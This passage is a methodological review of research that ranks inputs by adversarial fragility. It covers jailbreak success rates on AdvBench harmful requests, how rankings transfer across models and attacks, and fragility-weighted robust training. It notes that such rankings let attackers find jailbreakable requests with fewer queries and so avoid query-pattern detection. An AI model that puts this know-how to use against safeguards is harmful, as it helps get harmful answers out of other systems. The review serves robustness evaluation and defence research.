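Cheng and colleagues also divided all 520 requests into ten equal groups by fragility and attacked each group. The success rate was highest in the most fragile group and fell consistently from there. This is much better evidence than the test on the top 1%. Each group contains 52 requests, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the trend across the ten groups matters more than the result for any one of them. If the ranking were useless, the ten groups would land in perfectly descending order only about once in 3.6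 million tries. The average over all 520 requests is also a better baseline than five random requests, because its margin of error is only about 4 points.

The finding on steps depends on how researchers count failed attacks. One of the two attacks allowed up to 100 steps. Suppose it succeeds on one of five requests after 10 steps and fails on the other four after using all 100. The average is 10 steps if only successes count, and 82 if every request counts. For someone with a limited budget, the most useful figure is the total number of steps divided by the number of successes, which is 410 here.

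A high success rate may also include requests that the model would have answered without any attack. In *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), five open models gave harmful answers to an average of 36% of 100 harmful requests sent without an attack. If SALMAN's top tenth contained more such requests, its success rate would be higher even if its requests were no more sensitive to attack. GPT-2 is an extreme case because it has no safety training to overcome. Researchers could rule out this explanation by counting only requests that the model refuses without an attack, just as fooling rates include only inputs that a classifier labels correctly before the attack.

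In these jailbreak tests, Cheng and colleagues compared their ranking only with random selection. A simpler ranking, such as ordering requests by how likely the model is to refuse them in their plain form, might work as well.

### Why the rate on selected inputs is not the model's rate

In the example with 1,000 inputs, a tester who attacks only the top tenth will see a success rate of 30%, although the model's overall rate is

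0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 7.8% = 10%

Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues treat every success rate as an estimate that is meaningful only once the researcher specifies what counts as success, how the requests were drawn and what the attacker can do. They compare ignoring these differences to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

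Comparing two models by the attack success rate on each one's most fragile tenth of inputs can mislead. Each model has its own ranking, so the two tenths will usually contain different inputs. A model with a few very fragile inputs could have a higher success rate in its top tenth than a model with twice as many failures spread evenly over the dataset.

A tester can still estimate the overall rate of successful attacks by also attacking some of the remaining inputs. Suppose the tester attacks the top 100 inputs and 50 random ones from the other 900, and the attack succeeds on 30 of the top inputs and 4 of the random ones. The estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 8% = 10.2%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A plain random sample of 150 would have a margin of about 5 points but would find only about 15 successful attacks instead of 34. Random sampling is therefore the better choice unless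 the tester cares more about finding successful attacks to study than about measuring the rate accurately.

Many test sets are selected non-randomly even without a fragility score. Hong and colleagues chose half of their 100 requests because models often answered them without an attack, and the other half because models rarely did. This split makes the effects of both defences and attacks easier to see, but the average over the 100 requests doesn't estimate how a model would respond to harmful requests in general.

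The wording around a request can affect an attack's success rate as much as the choice of requests. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, tested seven open models on the same 520 AdvBench requests while adding or removing text around them. Under one attack, removing an instruction to be cautious and harmless raised the success rate from 22% to 31% for Llama 2 and from 1.5% to 6.5% for Llama 3. For another model, removing a fixed template sentence lowered the rate from 96% to zero. A ranked group of requests is therefore comparable with a random group only if their prompts have the same format. Machado and colleagues also reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that only four used statistical methods to analyse their success rates.

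The judge, usually another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful, can matter even more. Hong and colleagues had the same judge assess four sets of saved answers twice. It labelled 83% to 94% of the answers harmful when it was given the attack prompt along with each answer, but only 3% to 18% when it was given the original request instead.

Judge errors can also make a ranking look less useful than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 30% in the top tenth and 10% overall, and the judge wrongly labels 20% of harmless answers as harmful. The measured rates become 44% and 28%, so the top tenth's rate appears to be about 1.6 times the overall rate instead of three times.

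### Defenders and attackers

Developers and attackers can both use a ranking to find failures with fewer queries. A developer can compute the score on its own model, while someone attacking a closed model has to use a proxy. As Suya and colleagues point out, a service can recognise an attack from the pattern of past queries, so an attacker who needs 20 queries is harder to notice than one who needs 24,000. A defence that limits the number of queries would have to account for attacks that need very few.

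A ranking helps an attacker more when the attacker can choose among inputs. A spammer with 1,000 versions of an advertisement may not care which ones get past a filter, and could start with those most likely to succeed. Someone who wants the answer to one harmful request gains little from learning that a different request is easier to get answered.

An attacker can stop after the first success, but developers usually need to know about more than the easiest failures. In the example, a developer who fixes all 30 failures in the top tenth still has 70 elsewhere. Those 30 may also represent only a few distinct weaknesses. In SPADE and SALMAN, a pair of neighbours that the model moves far apart raises the scores of both, so similar texts can appear together at the top. To avoid using the whole budget on near-duplicates, a developer could group the texts first and attack the highest-scoring ones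 in each group.

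## Whether fragility belongs to the text, the model or the attack

Ranking a dataset takes work, so it helps if a ranking can be reused. Someone might rank texts with one attack and then face another, or rank them on an open model and attack a closed one. Whether the ranking still holds depends on where fragility comes from. On the text hypothesis, some texts are fragile for every model and every perturbation, so a ranking carries over to new models and new attacks. On the model hypothesis, each model has its own fragile texts, so a ranking carries over only to new attacks on the same model. On the attack hypothesis, each kind of perturbation has its own fragile texts, so a ranking carries over only to new models under the same kind of attack.

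All three can be partly true. Suppose a fragility score is the sum of a part that depends on the text alone, a part specific to that text and model, a part specific to that text and attack, and noise. Let t, m and a be the shares of the variance that come from the first three parts. If the parts are unrelated, the correlation between two rankings depends on what differs between them:

| What differs | Expected correlation |
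|---|---|
| The attack | t + m |
| The model | t + a |
| Both | t |

Noise lowers all three correlations.

### Two attacks on the same model

In 2023, Raina and Gales measured how well different attacks agree, and got opposite results for images and text. They ranked images by minimum perturbation size under FGSM and again under five other attacks, using three classifiers and two datasets. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.82 and 0.95.

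For text, Raina and Gales compared TextFooler with BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words. The correlations between the two attacks ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 on SST-2 and from 0.03 to 0.09 on Twitter Emotions. The correlation for BERT on SST-2 was 0.059, which can't be distinguished from zero because the threshold with 872 reviews is about 0.07.

If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.82 means that about 60% of the inputs in the most fragile tenth under one attack are also in the most fragile tenth under the other. At 0.165, the highest correlation for text, the overlap is about 16%, compared with 10% by chance. In the simple model above, t + m is at least 0.82 for images and at most 0.165 for text. Knowing both the text and the model is therefore little help in predicting how the text will rank under a new attack.

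Raina and Gales attribute the contrast to the edits each attack allows. Image attacks can all change any pixel, so they search much the same set of images. TextFooler takes replacements from a list of words with similar vectors, BAE takes words that the language model BERT predicts for that place in the sentence, and PWWS, a third attack, takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Suppose a review's label flips only when "gripping" becomes "tense". If "tense" is on TextFooler's list but not among BERT's predictions, the review is attackable under TextFooler but robust under BAE.

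The attacks also measure perturbation size differently. BAE lacks TextFooler's limit on the distance between words, so its minimum perturbation sizes are much smaller. Raina and Gales lowered the threshold for "attackable" from 0.15 to 0.03 for BAE to get a comparable number of texts.

This account is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out another cause. Neither attack is certain to find the closest rewrite, and if they missed it on different texts, the correlation would fall even if the true minimum distances agreed. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving both attacks the same pooled list of replacement words and the same distance measure. The allowed edits would be the main cause if the correlation then rose to the level seen for images, and the search methods would be if it stayed low.

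### Texts that resist every attack

Raina and Gales also ran TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and a genetic attack on the SST-2 test reviews, with each attack's default limits. Each attack alone succeeded on 61% to 85% of the reviews that a model had classified correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%.

If every attack found the same reviews easiest, the combined figure would be no higher than the strongest attack's alone. If the attacks succeeded independently of each other, at least one would succeed on nearly every review.

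| Model | Strongest attack alone | Any of the four | Any of the four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| XLNet | 79.1% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| ELECTRA | 76.1% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The real figures are closer to independence, which supports the attack hypothesis. But of the roughly 1,670 reviews that BERT classified correctly, about 65 withstood all four attacks, compared with the 5 expected under independence. So a small group of reviews does seem to be robust in general, at least for BERT and against word substitutions.

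A combined success rate near 100% means that a yes-or-no record of success under the default limits barely distinguishes one review from another. These limits also allow many unnatural rewrites, so the rate doesn't show that almost every review has a harmless edit that changes its label.

### The detector under a new attack

In a more practical test, Raina and Gales used their attackability detector, trained on TextFooler's results, to predict which texts BAE could easily flip on all four models. On SST-2, the detector, ELECTRA's confidence and the average confidence of the other three models all had F1 scores of 0.555.

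An exact tie between three different methods suggests that none of them was ranking the texts usefully. If a share p of the texts is attackable, a method that flags every text has an F1 of

2p / (1 + p)

This equals 0.555 when p is about 38%. The methods would tie like this if each did best by flagging almost everything. On Twitter Emotions, the three scores were 0.582 or 0.583.

The detector could still identify some of the reviews that were robust on all four models. On SST-2 it scored 0.250, against 0.129 for the average confidence of the three models it had learned from. This fits the excess of reviews that survived every attack. On Twitter the detector scored only 0.002 and the baseline 0.001. The baseline's score implies that at most one of the 2,000 tweets counted as robust, because if there had been more, flagging every tweet would have scored higher. The Twitter data therefore can't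 show whether the detector works for robust texts.

The image detector, by contrast, still worked on a stronger attack than the one it was trained on. Trained on FGSM and tested on PGD, it identified attackable images with an F1 of 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100. Using the average confidence of the models it had learned from gave slightly lower F1 scores of 0.754 and 0.871.

### Do different models fail on the same inputs?

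The detector still worked on ELECTRA when the attack stayed the same, which suggests that some texts are fragile for more than one model. Evidence from 2026 makes it possible to measure this overlap in newer models.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, applied six kinds of rewrite to 500 MMLU questions, including added distractions and rearranged sentences. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B and counted a failure only when the model had answered the original question correctly. Models also tend to make the same mistakes on unedited questions, so without this condition, questions that are merely difficult for both models could appear fragile for both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even when both are wrong, especially among the more accurate ones.

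The two models' fragility scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 on the 378 questions that both originally got right. This is clearly above zero, but the two rankings are far from identical. The true agreement may be higher, because each score is based on only six versions of a question and most questions had no failures.

Qwen's failures depended on both the question and the rewrite. It failed on 193 of 2,394 rewritten versions, and these came from 93 of its 399 questions. If the failures had been spread randomly, about 158 questions would have had at least one, so some questions are more fragile than others. But only one of the 93 failed under all six rewrites. An AI-assisted check of 100 questions rejected every example from three of the six kinds of rewrite because the rewriting might have changed the task, so some of the failures may have been reasonable responses to a different question.

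Fragility can depend on even smaller details, such as the order of the answer options. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues put the options for reading questions in four different orders. Of 32 rewrites that made Qwen fail in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four.

The margin nevertheless predicted failures fairly well across kinds of rewrite, with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma. Adding two measurements of how the rewrite changed the hidden states raised these to 0.953 and 0.910, even for questions and kinds of rewrite left out of the fitting. But those measurements require the rewritten question, so they can't be used to rank questions before someone has chosen an edit. A formula fitted on one model also worked on the other, but this doesn't show that the two models have the same fragile questions.

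Mishra and colleagues' results on physics problems support the same conclusion as the correlation of 0.44. Llama and Qwen shared 25 sensitive problems, while unrelated lists of the same lengths would share about 16.

### How much depends on a single training run

Qwen and Gemma have different developers, data and designs, so comparing them does not show why their fragile questions differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences by training 150 small models of the same design. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data collections, then made two safety-trained versions of each model that differed only in the order of the safety-training examples. They measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each model, and corrected the correlations for sampling noise.

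| What two models share | Correlation | Success of one model's top tenth on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% as often |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 93% as often |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% as often |

Most of the drop comes from changing the run, not the data. Repeating one run with the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, so even tiny differences in computation changed which prompts worked. This is direct evidence that part of fragility is specific to one trained model.

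The final column is still encouraging for choosing what to attack, because the prompts that worked best on one model worked almost as often on a model trained on different data. Finer comparisons carried over less well. Many of the prompts combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates, which are fixed wordings placed around a request. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on another model trained on the same data in only 27% of pairs.

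Some templates are strong and some requests are easy on every model, which makes any two models look similar. Before Chang and colleagues subtracted both effects, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.210 higher than between models from different runs. Afterward, it was 0.525 higher. The general strength of a template or request therefore carries over between models much better than the success of a particular combination of the two. The models had at most a billion weights and came from one family, so agreement between unrelated commercial models could be lower.

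Averages over whole benchmarks also show that perturbations affect models differently. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. Extra characters around the prompt lowered their accuracy by 0.8 and 1.9 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. A single perturbation changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases.

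Testing a model with one attack does not reveal how it will respond to another. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested four models with two kinds of misleading text, one offering a false conclusion and one offering false evidence. In all four models, each kind caused failures that the other did not. One model, Jev 1.13, originally answered 1,365 tasks correctly but stayed correct under both kinds on only 13% of them.

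Edits can also affect models differently even when the models fail on the same inputs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) perturbed moral dilemmas and found that agreement between models' verdicts rose by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by 1.8 points where at least one model had changed its verdict. An edit can therefore change one model's verdict and bring it closer to the others'.

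### SALMAN's rankings from proxy models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a ranking made on one model can be reused on another. They ranked AdvBench's harmful requests on one model and attacked a second model with the top 1%. The table gives the success rates of one jailbreak attack.

| Model used for the ranking | Attack on GPT-2 | Attack on Llama 2 7B | Attack on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
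| GPT-2 | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 56% | 48% |

Using another model's ranking lowered the attack's success rate by at most 8 percentage points. The model under attack made more difference, with average success rates of 60% for GPT-2, 53% for Llama 2 and 43% for Llama 3.

These figures fit two opposite explanations. The three rankings may have picked the same requests, in which case a proxy works well. Or they may have picked different requests that happened to be equally easy to attack, in which case the ranking may not matter. Adding a random group of requests to the table would help to decide between these explanations, but only if the groups were much larger than five. With groups of five, a gap of 8 points is only two tries out of 25.

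Comparing the lists would not require more attacks. Two random lists of five from 520 requests share 0.05 requests on average, so an overlap of three or four would be strong evidence that the rankings agree at the top. A rank correlation over all 520 would be even better. Cheng and colleagues also attacked each tenth of the dataset, so they could sort those results by each proxy's ranking and check whether the success rate still falls from the most fragile tenth to the least.

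A score based on hidden states may not always carry over from one model to another. In *Fragile Reasoning*, replacing hidden states from an altered maths problem with those from the original repaired 72% of Llama-3-8B's failures, 5% of Mistral-7B's and none of Qwen2.5-7B's. The same kinds of edit seem to upset these models through different internal mechanisms.

### Can a score avoid choosing an attack?

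SALMAN's formula uses no edits, so with fixed settings it gives one ranking for a model and dataset, whatever perturbation comes later. This saves the user from choosing an attack, but it doesn't make the attacks agree. Suppose the rankings from k attacks all have correlation c with one another. The highest correlation that a single ranking can have with all of them equally is

√( (1 + (k − 1)c) / k )

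For two attacks with c = 0.165, the limit is 0.76. With c = 0.1, it is 0.57 for four attacks and 0.44 for ten. With c = 0.82, as for images, it is still 0.92 for ten attacks. A general score for text can therefore be useful against many attacks, but it must compromise between them.

The distance measure determines which perturbations weigh most in a fragility score. SALMAN treats two texts as close if their first-layer vectors are close. A typo that splits a word into unfamiliar tokens may move this vector further than replacing "good" with "bad". The score would then reflect the model's response to a change of opinion more than its response to a typo. A different embedding would give different neighbours and so favour different perturbations. The choice of output measure matters too. *How Perturbations Propagate* finds that the order of perturbations from mild to severe is only partly consistent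 across models.

Distances also leave out direction, and two edits can shift a hidden state equally far but have very different effects on the answer. Hu and colleagues took 72 rewrites that had made Qwen fail and moved the hidden state halfway back towards its value for the original question. This corrected 51% of the answers, while random moves of the same length corrected 3%. A score therefore needs some assumption about which directions later edits will take. SALMAN assumes they will resemble the differences between neighbouring texts in the dataset.

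In the published tests, the ranking also depended on the choice of perturbation, because Cheng and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, and sometimes the amount of pruning, from one editing tool to another. They could test whether one ranking works for all the tools by applying every tool to the same texts and correlating the resulting changes in output. If the texts that change most differ from tool to tool, no choice of neighbours will produce a ranking that suits them all.

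## Choosing and weighting examples for robust training

Adversarial training normally attacks every training example, and the attacks take up most of the computation. With a fragility ranking, a developer can treat examples differently. For images, adversarial training looks for the model F that minimizes

average over i of wᵢ × max { loss(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ εᵢ }

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, εᵢ is the largest perturbation allowed, and wᵢ is the example's weight in the loss. The standard method uses the same ε for every image and sets every wᵢ to 1. A developer with a ranking can attack only the fragile images, allow larger perturbations for them, or raise their wᵢ. Unequal weights also work in ordinary training, with no attack at all.

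### Attacking only the fragile examples

PGD, a common attack in adversarial training, repeats FGSM's gradient step several times in small increments. With ten steps, each image needs ten passes through the network for the attack and one to update the model. Attacking only 40% of the images and training on the rest unaltered takes an average of 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5 passes per image instead of 11. The reduction could be larger for text, because TextFooler runs the model far more times per input.

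Raina and Gales ranked 10,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, attacked those at the top of the list and further trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the results. They compared ranking by their attackability detector, ranking by the classifier's entropy and random ranking, then measured how often PGD fooled each retrained classifier on test images. The detector's ranking produced the most robust classifier whatever share of the images they attacked, and attacking 40% was enough for competitive gains.

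The result fits the detector's accuracy on this classifier. In identifying images that PGD could easily flip, the detector had an F1 of 0.797, compared with 0.694 for the classifier's own confidence. But Raina and Gales had trained the detector on the same 10,000 validation images, using FGSM attacks on three other classifiers. They had therefore already attacked these images before ranking them, so the detector saves work only if someone reuses it. They did not repeat the training experiment on text, where their detector did little better than chance when the attack differed from the one used to train it.

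### Stronger perturbations for fragile images

In *SPADE*, Cheng and colleagues attacked every image but allowed larger perturbations for the 45,000 images they ranked highest. They reasoned that some images contain more features that a small perturbation can exploit, so these images need a stronger defence.

The paper's description of the MNIST experiment is inconsistent. The text gives a perturbation limit of 0.3 for both the 45,000 fragile images and the rest, which would make the ranking irrelevant. The results table gives limits of 0.2 and 0.4, and is probably right because the random baseline used the same two limits. The accuracies below are averages over eight training runs, measured under the strongest of the three attacks tested.

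| Training on MNIST | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every image | 94.38% | 70.23% |
| 0.2 or 0.4 at random | 97.81% | 83.09% |
| 0.4 for fragile images, 0.2 for the rest | 97.28% | 88.46% |

The ranking appears to add 5.4 percentage points to accuracy under attack, but the gain may come simply from giving the larger limit to more images. The guided method gave it to 75% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. If the baseline chose between the two limits with equal probability, it gave the larger one to only about 50%, so its average limit was 0.30, compared with 0.35 for the guided method. The mix of limits matters a great deal, since using 0.4 on every image gave a poor result. A fairer baseline would give the larger limit to 45,000 images chosen at random.

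The CIFAR-10 experiment has a similar imbalance, and the methods also differ in another way. Its limits are on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack changes pixels by up to 8.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for every image | 81.57% | 50.35% |
| 12 for every image | 76.93% | 51.62% |
| 14 for every image | 75.12% | 51.79% |
| 12 or 14 at random | 76.09% | 51.77% |
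| 14 for fragile images, 12 for the rest | 81.38% | 53.61% |

Training every image with a limit of 12 gives almost the same accuracy under attack as training every image with a limit of 14. Choosing between these limits is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of nearly two points, let alone the five-point gain in clean accuracy. The more likely cause is that the guided method also skipped the attack on any image that the classifier got wrong before perturbation. Cheng and colleagues added this step to improve clean accuracy and don't describe it for any of the baselines. The step also works against the ranking's purpose, because it makes training easier on some of the most difficult images.

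### SALMAN's weights for texts

In *SALMAN*, Cheng and colleagues weight the training examples differently. They argue that a model rarely learns anything general from robust texts, while fragile ones force it to learn more useful distinctions. They describe two ways to turn the ranking into weights.

The linear version sorts n training texts from most to least fragile and gives the text at position r a weight of about

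w = 1 − r/n

with r = 0 for the most fragile text. The stepped version gives the most fragile 25% a larger weight, such as 2. The weights then fall in steps from 1 to 0, and the most robust 5% get a weight of about 0.

Under the linear version, the most fragile quarter of the texts has 44% of the total weight. Under the stepped version it has about 59%, if the weights in the middle average 0.5. Unequal weights also reduce the amount of data that effectively contributes to training. A standard estimate of the effective number of examples is

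(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals n when all weights are equal and 0.75n for the linear version. Any benefit from emphasizing fragile texts has to outweigh this loss.

### Combining the weights with ROSE

Cheng and colleagues also added their weights to an existing method for robust fine-tuning. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, update only some of a model's weights at each training step. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, the model processes each input twice with different random units switched off by dropout, giving two sets of label probabilities, P and P′. The difference between them is

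L_KL = KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P)

ROSE computes how strongly each model weight affects this difference. It then freezes the weights with the strongest effect and updates the others to reduce the classification loss. The idea is that weights sensitive to a small internal disturbance are likely to be learning superficial patterns.

The combined loss in *SALMAN* is the average over texts of

w(x) × L_task(x) + λ L_KL

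where L_task is the classification loss and λ sets the influence of the second term. This doesn't match ROSE, which uses L_KL only to decide which weights to freeze and then discards its gradient. If Cheng and colleagues trained with the loss as printed, they changed two things at once. The extra term probably doesn't explain their gains, though. Jiang and colleagues tried adding a similar penalty to ROSE, and accuracy on adversarial texts fell on two of the three tasks that Cheng and colleagues later used.

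Those tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Besides SST-2, they are RTE, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another, and QNLI, in which it judges whether a passage answers a question. AdvGLUE is a harder version, built by applying 14 kinds of attack to GLUE texts and having people check the results. AdvGLUE keeps GLUE's training data, as *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) explains, so researchers can train a model once and test it on both. The table shows RoBERTa-base's accuracy on AdvGLUE.

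| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ROSE | ROSE with SALMAN weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 24.05% | 37.67% | 41.22% |
| RTE | 28.15% | 35.49% | 40.75% |
| QNLI | 27.43% | 44.19% | 48.02% |

The weights improved performance on adversarial texts without lowering accuracy on the original GLUE texts. Accuracy on the originals stayed the same for SST-2 and RTE and rose from 92.19% to 92.81% for QNLI.

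The gains are much less certain than they look, because the test sets are small. The ROSE results are identical to those of Jiang and colleagues, who used AdvGLUE's development sets. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also uses these sets, because the full test set isn't public, and lists 148 texts for SST-2, 81 for RTE and 148 for QNLI. The gains therefore amount to about five, four and six texts, or 15 in total. If only one of the two models was right on 75 of the 377 texts, a gain of 15 would mean a split of 45 to 30, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

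A larger test could settle the question. *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022) reports full test sets of 1,420 texts for SST-2, 304 for RTE and 968 for QNLI. Using the full SST-2 set would reduce the margin of error for a single accuracy figure from about 8 points to about 2.5.

The matching figures also suggest that Cheng and colleagues copied the ROSE results instead of rerunning the method. Jiang and colleagues averaged five training runs, while Cheng and colleagues don't report how many they used. Small differences in software or settings could change a few answers. On QNLI, two versions of ROSE differ by more than nine points.

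All three tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Even with SALMAN's weights, the model scores below 50% on every task, because AdvGLUE consists of texts altered to mislead models. Using a larger model made far more difference than the weights did. With ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 56% on SST-2, 62% on RTE and 63% on QNLI.

### Robustness scores and closeness to the pretrained model

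Cheng and colleagues also tested the weights without ROSE, by fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2 on SST-2 and CoLA. They compared the models on a whole-model robustness score from earlier work, using eight kinds of edit, such as dropping nouns, swapping words or changing characters. The weighted model scored higher in 28 of the 32 comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in one.

The largest gains came on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. When the last word was missing, for instance, BERT's score rose from 0.34 to 0.72. But many of these edits change the correct answer. "The cat chased the mouse" is acceptable and "The cat the mouse" is not, so a model that gives both the same label is wrong about one of them. A higher score on CoLA could therefore mean that the model has become less sensitive to grammar. On SST-2, where dropping a word usually leaves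 the opinion unchanged, the scores were already above 0.8 and rose by at most 0.16.

They also claim that weighted fine-tuning keeps a model closer to its pretrained version. Fine-tuning can overwrite general knowledge of language with shortcuts for one task, so a model that changes less may keep more of this knowledge. They compared the two versions layer by layer using CKA and STIR, which measure how similar two models' internal representations of the same texts are. A score of 1 means the representations match.

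They report gains of up to 54%. That figure comes from a single measurement, the STIR score for GPT-2's last layer on CoLA, which rose from 0.469 to 0.723. The same score rose by less than 1% in every other layer. The last layer also moved closer to the pretrained version on the other two datasets, but by less in absolute terms. Its score rose from 0.286 to 0.339 on RTE and from 0.053 to 0.087 on SST-2.

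The weighted model was about as accurate as the ordinary one on SST-2 (92.32% against 92.31%, a difference of less than one review out of 872). On CoLA, the weighted model was more accurate, at 77.1% against 74.7%, a difference of about 25 sentences out of 1,000.

A model can stay close to its pretrained version without being robust. One that learned nothing in fine-tuning would match it perfectly. SALMAN's linear weights average 0.5, and Cheng and colleagues don't describe scaling them up to average 1. Under plain gradient descent, the unscaled weights would halve the average update size, so the model would move less even if the ranking were useless. Some popular training algorithms adjust for the overall scale of the loss, which would remove most of this effect, but the weighting would still reduce the effective amount of data.

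To separate the effect of the ranking from these side effects, Cheng and colleagues could run a simple control that assigns the same set of weights to texts at random. If the model still became more robust and stayed as close to its pretrained version, the ranking would not be the cause. They report no such control for any of the fine-tuning experiments, nor a comparison with weights based on confidence or text length.

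### The case for emphasizing fragile examples

The best-known argument for unequal weights comes from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT. GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change the classifier's answer, and gives more weight to images that need fewer steps.

According to the paper, the loss alone does not give fragile images enough influence during adversarial training. These images should have a higher loss under attack and so influence training more, but the model trains on the worst perturbation of every image and learns to prevent high losses everywhere, which suppresses the difference.

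A network trained with GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 kept an accuracy of 53.76% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed the attack slightly by multiplying the network's label scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities during the search for a perturbation. This reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.89%.

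Multiplying all the label scores by 10 doesn't change which label wins, but it can change the direction of the attack. The gradient of the loss pushes the image towards each wrong label in proportion to that label's probability. Suppose the correct label has a score of 1, its closest rival 0.9 and eight other labels 0.5 each. Only 16% of the push goes towards the closest rival, because the other eight labels together are much more probable. After the scores are multiplied by 10, the closest rival's share rises to 87%. An attack on the original scores may therefore waste much of the push on labels that are unlikely to win.

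Hitaj and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT partly hides the gradients that an attack needs, which makes it seem more robust than it is. Against standard adversarial training, the modified attack was weaker than the original, leaving an accuracy of 52.61%. An attacker can try both versions, so the fair comparison uses the lower accuracy for each network, which is 46.73% for standard adversarial training and 43.89% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT then trails by nearly three points instead of leading by seven. GAIRAT still gives some protection, and the comparison uses only one network for each method. But it shows that a weighting scheme can appear to improve robustness when it has only made one attack less effective.

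Attackers don't usually need to know the example weights. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that multiplying an image's loss by a fixed positive number doesn't change which perturbation maximizes it. But if the weight depends on the model's output, an attack that accounts for the weight can follow a different gradient, so a fair test should include such an attack.

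SALMAN's fine-tuned models need to be tested with new attacks aimed at each of them, because AdvGLUE's texts are fixed. A model may do better on those texts because it no longer has the weaknesses exploited by the attacks used to create them, while other rewrites of the same texts would still mislead it.

### Hard examples and overfitting

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue the opposite, that pushing a model too hard to fit difficult images makes it less robust. They defined an image's difficulty as its average loss under attack over all of training. They then trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images, the 10,000 hardest and a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class.

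When PGD training used the easiest images, the network did not overfit, meaning that its accuracy under attack on new images did not decline as training went on. That accuracy did decline with random images, and training on the hardest images failed altogether, with even more severe overfitting. An upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, which suggests that fitting hard images forces the output to change very steeply as the input changes.

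The same pattern appeared when the network trained on all the images. It fitted the easy images first, and its errors under attack on new images began to rise later, while it was fitting the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues therefore gave hard images less weight, making each image's weight proportional to the probability the network assigned to the correct label under attack. With this weighting, a fast version of adversarial training reached 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, compared with 44.48% for the method it was built on.

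They found that varying the perturbation limit can work in the same direction. One successful method, instancewise adversarial training, ends up giving smaller limits to harder images, which is the opposite of SPADE's rule.

These results don't show that emphasizing fragile texts must fail, because an example can be hard or fragile without being both. Liu and colleagues also found that adding harder images to the training set could help if training stopped early enough.

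Liu and colleagues' findings apply less directly to SALMAN's fine-tuning, which weights unaltered texts and runs no attacks. In their experiments, training on even the hardest 10,000 unaltered images gave reasonable accuracy on new images without severe overfitting. The risk of overfitting is greatest when a method combines high weights with strong attacks, as GAIRAT does. On this evidence, developers who use adversarial training should be wary of giving extra weight to the most fragile examples. Weighting in ordinary fine-tuning seems safer, but there is little evidence so far that it helps.

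### Examples with the wrong label

Some of the hardest images in Liu and colleagues' experiments were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Giving such examples extra weight teaches the model mistakes.

SALMAN's score doesn't use labels, so a wrong label doesn't raise it directly. A wrong label could raise the score indirectly if someone computes the ranking on a model that has already memorized the label. Suppose a positive review is mislabelled as negative. To reproduce the label, the model must move the review away from similar positive reviews and towards the negative ones. This increases the review's DMD with its neighbours, so it rises in the ranking.

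The effect on training could be substantial. Suppose 2% of all labels are wrong, but 6% are wrong in the most fragile quarter of the texts. Under the stepped weights, mislabeled texts would have nearly 4% of the total weight, about double their share of the dataset.

When labels are unreliable, researchers often let the model learn how much weight to give each example. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) gives more weight to training examples that improve performance on a small set of examples with labels known to be correct. When the researchers mislabelled 40% of the images in other classes as "background", ordinary training soon began to overfit, while accuracy with learned weights held steady.

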